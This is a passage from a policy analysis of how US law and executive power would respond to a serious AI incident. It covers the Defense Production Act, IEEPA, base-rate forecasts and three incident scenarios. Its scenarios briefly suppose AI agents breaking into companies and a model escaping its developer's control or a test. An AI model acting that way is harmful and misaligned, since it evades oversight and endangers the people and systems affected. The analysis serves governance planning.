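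Lewis tried to deal with the problem in his 2004 article by accounting for an agency's size, its type of work, and whether one party controlled both branches when the agency was created. He also tried other measures of the politics at the time, such as the size of the majority in Congress. Statutory agencies still lasted longer. But he acknowledged that he lacked the ideal measure, which would be how strongly an agency's clients supported it, so his controls reduce the problem but don't remove it.

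Selection could also bias the comparison in the other direction. Lewis argues that Congress shields an agency from the president mainly when it expects presidents to disagree with the agency's work. Those agencies start with a powerful opponent, so a simple comparison might understate how much their legal protections help. These data don't show which bias is larger.

Political support explains two differences in outcome better than legal basis does. The same secretarial order separated offshore revenue, leasing and enforcement, but in 2026 Doug Burgum merged only leasing and enforcement. The legal basis was identical, so it can't explain why the revenue office stayed separate. The National Counterterrorism Center and the National Intelligence Council also fared differently in the recent cuts, although both are statutory.

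FEMA is the best evidence that the law matters in its own right. The 2026 ruling against halving its staff rested on the text of the 2006 act, which did not exist when a secretary took away its preparedness work in 2005. FEMA may also have had more defenders by 2026, but the unions could not have made that argument in court without the act.

Lewis's data record whether Congress created an agency and gave its leaders fixed terms, but not whether the law protects its staff or its work. They therefore would not show the difference between FEMA's statute and the weaker one behind the US Agency for International Development.

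## Which route a change in AI authority would take after a serious incident

After a serious AI incident, the president or a department would very probably take the first legal step, most likely within days. A statute letting the government inspect, license or halt frontier models is much less certain, with perhaps a 30 percent chance of passing within two years, and a far higher chance if many people had died. Nobody appears to have published a forecast of either outcome, so these estimates are based on the earlier disasters and on judgment about how AI differs.

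### Counting the earlier cases

In five of the seven responses from Three Mile Island to Hugging Face, an executive act came first. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates probabilities from short records like this one, says that if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is (s + 1) / (n + 2). Here that gives 6/9, or a 67 percent chance that an executive act comes first after the next incident.

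The rule assumes that, before any trials, every underlying success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the record, so three successes in three trials give an estimate of 80 percent rather than 100.

| Way of counting | Executive act first | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| All seven responses | 5 of 7 | 67% |
| Without Hugging Face, where the first order only changed vocabulary | 4 of 6 | 63% |
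| One entry per disaster | 4 of 5 | 71% |

These figures are rough. Even if the seven responses were a random sample, the 90 percent range for the true rate would be about 40 to 89 percent under the rule's assumptions. They are not a random sample, because all seven are famous cases and three of them followed the September 11 attacks, so those three shared a president and a public mood.

The same method gives a starting point for the second question. Six of the responses are more than two years old. Congress passed an ordinary statute within two years in three of them, for which the method gives 50 percent. Only the act creating the TSA added much new power over private parties, and for one case in six the method gives 25 percent.

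### Adjusting for AI

The chance that an executive act comes first should be higher than the count suggests, at about 90 percent if any legal act follows. The Commerce Department can already order a developer to restrict a model, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026, whereas in 2001 no official had the authority to replace the airlines' screeners with federal employees. The two exceptions in the record are also weak precedents, because Bush had signed an executive order on homeland security six weeks before the TSA act, and Congress wrote the Katrina act to restrain a department that had itself failed.

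Control of Congress matters less for the government's first step after an incident than for later ones. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Democrats will take over the committees when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. They could hold hearings on an incident within days, but they could hardly pass a law before a department sent a company a letter directing it to act. A hostile Congress can refuse to fund what a president creates without it, but a directive to one company needs very little funding.

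The president's own wishes matter more. A president who wanted to avoid regulating developers could ask them for new promises instead of issuing a legally binding order. Congress might then act first, which accounts for most of the remaining 10 percent.

The bills already drafted and the Democratic majorities make a new coercive statute more likely, while Trump's veto makes it less likely. The number of deaths would probably matter more than these factors.

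### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act gives a president several powers, the mildest of which is to demand information. Biden used that power for his reporting rule. Three months after he signed his order, Boak (2024) wrote in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the reports were about to begin. After an incident, a president could quickly impose a similar duty. Doing so would be awkward for Trump, who revoked the original, but a narrower demand for records about one incident would be easier to defend.

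Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government move its own orders to the front of a company's queue. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates this well-established and regular use from the title's uncertain ones. If hackers shut down a power grid, officials could use this power to give the engineers repairing the grid access to a developer's best model ahead of other customers.

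Title I also lets the president require a company to accept contracts and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he thinks necessary. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Rozenshtein reports that James Baker, a former military appeals judge, thinks the text does not clearly allow the government to demand a product the company doesn't normally make. By default, federal regulations also let a company reject such an order.

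That makes it hard to use the act to change a model. Rozenshtein was writing about Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat in February 2026 to force Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. He thought a retrained model looked much more like a new product than the same model offered on different contract terms did. After an incident, the government would more likely want safeguards added than removed, but the legal difficulty would be the same. A developer could also claim that its training choices are protected speech, a question courts have not settled.

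The act is even less suited to switching a model off, because Congress wrote it to make companies produce things. A president could try to allocate all of a data center's capacity to defense work, leaving none for the dangerous model. But to control the general civilian market for a material under Title I, he must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, which would be an odd finding for a model he wanted nobody to use. He also could not seize the data center under the act, because Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

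A less coercive part of the act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies, as the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) mentions. Companies that follow an approved agreement get a defense against antitrust claims, which the Accord can't give its signatories. If developers wanted to delay a dangerous kind of model together after an incident, an approved agreement would be a legally safer way to do so.

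The president can also change which department holds these powers. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), a local news report from Fingerlakes1.com, describes an executive order that let both departments use some of the act's energy powers independently. Trump could use a similar order to give the Secretary of Commerce or Homeland Security the lead on AI under the act. That would change who has authority within a day, but it would not add any new powers.

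Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed for ten months in 1990 and 1991 and again in October and November 2025. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the Senate Appropriations Committee's text for the current stopgap funding law, moved the next expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. A president who faced an incident during a lapse would have to rely on other laws.

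### Emergency economic powers and the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, has no such expiry date. Once a president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat, he can block or restrict certain foreign-related transactions, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (2026).

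If a foreign group used an American model to attack a water system, Trump could use IEEPA to freeze the group's property and forbid American developers and cloud companies to deal with it. He might also try to cut off all customers in the country that sheltered the group. But IEEPA would be of little use if a model escaped its American developer's control with no foreign involvement, and it would be hard to apply to Americans using an American model in the United States.

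Developers could also argue that IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials" covers the text a model sends to a customer abroad. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The argument would be weaker if the text was working attack code.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the Court distinguished the power to regulate imports, which IEEPA gives the president, from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. A president therefore probably could not use IEEPA to fund a regulator by charging developers a fee on foreign sales. The ruling leaves the president's power to block transactions largely intact.

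Rozenshtein reads the decision as a warning about the Defense Production Act too, because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts are skeptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. This reading warrants some caution because only three justices joined the part of the opinion that relied on the doctrine, and the Defense Production Act gives the president far more explicit power over companies than IEEPA does.

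| Law | What a president could order after an incident | Main weakness in court |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, information powers | Records and test results | Demands unrelated to national defense |
| Defense Production Act, priority orders | Government access before other customers | Few, for products already on sale |
| Defense Production Act, compelled contracts and allocation | New work, or control over how a developer uses its services and facilities | Unclear whether it covers new products or shutdowns |
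| IEEPA | No dealings with named foreigners | Needs a foreign threat; exempts informational materials |
| Export Control Reform Act | A license for foreign access to a model | Unclear whether remote use is an export |

A developer would probably obey an order under protest and ask a judge to suspend it, which Rozenshtein thinks could take only days. Companies have won such cases. Hegseth dropped his threat to use the Defense Production Act and instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes how a federal district court found the Pentagon's measures unlawful and blocked them. But that dispute was about contract terms, and a judge would be much slower to let a developer turn a model back on while people were dying.

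A developer might also choose not to sue. Anthropic negotiated over the June directive, while a customer, the legal technology company Legion, challenged it in court after Legion's Canadian staff lost access, according to an article on Mondaq. Baker, whom Rozenshtein quotes, says a president can sometimes get what he wants just by having a power available.

### Three incidents

The estimates below are for incidents under the current president, with the laws as they stood in early December 2026. "New statute" means one that gives the government power to inspect, license or halt frontier models.

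| | Contained breach | Costly attack on infrastructure | Mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AI agents break into several companies; nobody dies | An AI-run attack cuts off a region's power for a week and costs $20 billion | A pathogen designed with a model's help kills thousands |
| Likely first instrument | New promises, or a directive to one developer | Directive to a developer and priority orders for repairs, then an executive order | Orders to suspend the model, then an executive order |
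| Time to first act | Days to three months | Days | Hours to days |
| Chance of a new statute within two years | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Most likely arrangement two years later | Voluntary review | Executive control, plus a legal duty to report incidents | A statutory regulator, just opening |

Smaller incidents are more common than larger ones. If half of serious incidents were contained breaches, 40 percent were costly attacks and 10 percent caused mass casualties, and the chances of a new statute after each type were 10, 40 and 80 percent, the overall chance would be 5 + 16 + 8, or 29 percent. It would be higher if severe incidents made up a larger share.

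#### A contained breach

The government responded to the first serious incident, at Hugging Face, with the Accord. After a second, Trump could ask the companies to strengthen it. The Commerce Department might issue a directive if the model was already on sale and the developer refused to cooperate. A directive would be less useful against an unreleased model that had escaped from a test, because there would be no foreign customers to cut off.

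Congress would probably hold hearings and might pass a law requiring incidents to be reported, which Trump might well sign. If the breach happened after 20 January 2027, the two-year mark would fall in the next president's term, and that president could drop anything Trump had set up without Congress.

#### A costly attack on infrastructure

The route would depend heavily on who was to blame. If a foreign state had directed the attack, Trump could use IEEPA against the attackers and priority orders to put American models to work on defense. Developers might get more government business and few new restrictions. Trump has been willing to use the Defense Production Act for production, and invoked it in a memorandum of 11 June 2026 over limited capacity and supply chains for munitions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply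 chains*. If a developer had ignored warnings about its model, a directive against that developer would be much more likely.

Congress has not always treated attacks on infrastructure as urgent. A 2015 law protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. It had already lapsed twice when hackers attacked water systems in several states in the summer of 2026. Congress then extended it by only ten weeks, to 11 December. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) attributes the short extension to Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate homeland security committee, who wanted changes on free speech. Paul will lose the chairmanship in January, and a week-long blackout would put far more pressure on Congress than those attacks did.

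The annual defense bill could carry a short clause but probably not a full licensing system, so 40 percent seems high enough. If an incident happened before the end of 2026, negotiators would already be working on this year's bill. According to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), the House passed its version in July but the Senate failed to start debate, so any talks would probably be informal. If an incident happened early in 2027, the clause might have to wait for the next defense bill, probably in December of that year.

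#### Mass casualties

Officials would order the developer to suspend the model before deciding which statute best supported the order, and they would argue about their authority later. The developer would almost certainly comply.

Congress could move very fast in this case, as it did after Pearl Harbor. The quickest law to write would again give the president broad temporary powers and leave the design of a regulator for later. Trump might want those powers, and if he vetoed a bill that limited them, it would be easier than in an ordinary year to find enough Republicans to override him.

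A new regulator would probably open 14 to 18 months after the disaster, as most of the earlier bodies did, and would probably outlast anything created by executive order. The bigger danger may be a law that fits one disaster too closely. If a pathogen killed thousands of people, Congress might write excellent rules on biology and almost nothing about AI agents that escape their developers.

### Which route would be better?

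Orders are quicker than statutes to issue and to correct. Commerce lifted its June directive after 18 days. If Congress had written the same restriction into law, Anthropic might have waited a year for a second act to remove it. Quick correction matters for frontier AI because nobody yet knows which safeguards work best.

But a mistake is easy to correct only if the president wants to correct it. An Atlantic Council analysis of the Fable 5 episode criticizes officials for negotiating the terms for lifting the directive in private, which left no guidance for the next company. One government department had a testing agreement with Anthropic while another was calling the company a supply-chain risk.

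A statute can set public criteria, pay for staff and give companies a right to appeal, which are strong reasons to prefer one for any lasting system. But the wording matters more than the route, because a statute can still be used arbitrarily. Grabow (2026), in the Cato Institute essay *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have used that statute to subsidize favored industries under an ever wider idea of national defense. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) gives a recent example. An AI law that let the president halt any model "in the national interest" would be just as easy to abuse.

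The Atlantic Council analysis proposes a mixture of the two routes. It wants the administration to publish criteria for restricting a model at once, and Congress to write them into law afterwards. CAISI would evaluate models, and the export-control bureau could restrict one only after CAISI made a written finding against it. In an emergency, the government would have to:

- put in writing its evidence of broad and continuing harm before suspending a model
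- send that finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both houses within 48 hours
- let the order expire after 30 days unless it had new evidence.

The time limit would not have affected the June directive, which ended sooner. The requirement for a written finding might have affected it, because Commerce did not publicly disclose a specific threat and would have had to describe one to Congress by 14 June. The proposal's weak point is renewal. If the same officials judge their own new evidence, they could renew an order every month for years. Having a judge review each renewal would help, and the emergency would usually be less pressing by then.

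Developers may also stop sharing test results with CAISI if it can use them to start a restriction, as the analysis acknowledges. The analysis suggests that review should not depend on what companies volunteer, but CAISI would then need a legal right to get the information another way, and only Congress can provide that right.

An expiry date on a law is more dangerous than one on an order. The Defense Production Act and the cyber information law both lapsed during the shutdown in the fall of 2025, when Congress was fighting about other things. Industry groups quoted by Federal News Network say Trump's clearinghouse for software flaws relies on the cyber law's protections. Another lapse could therefore disrupt the clearinghouse during an attack. There is a case for making Congress revisit an AI law every few years, since its technical thresholds will go out of date. A term of about five years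 would do that, as long as it didn't end on the same day as the government's funding.
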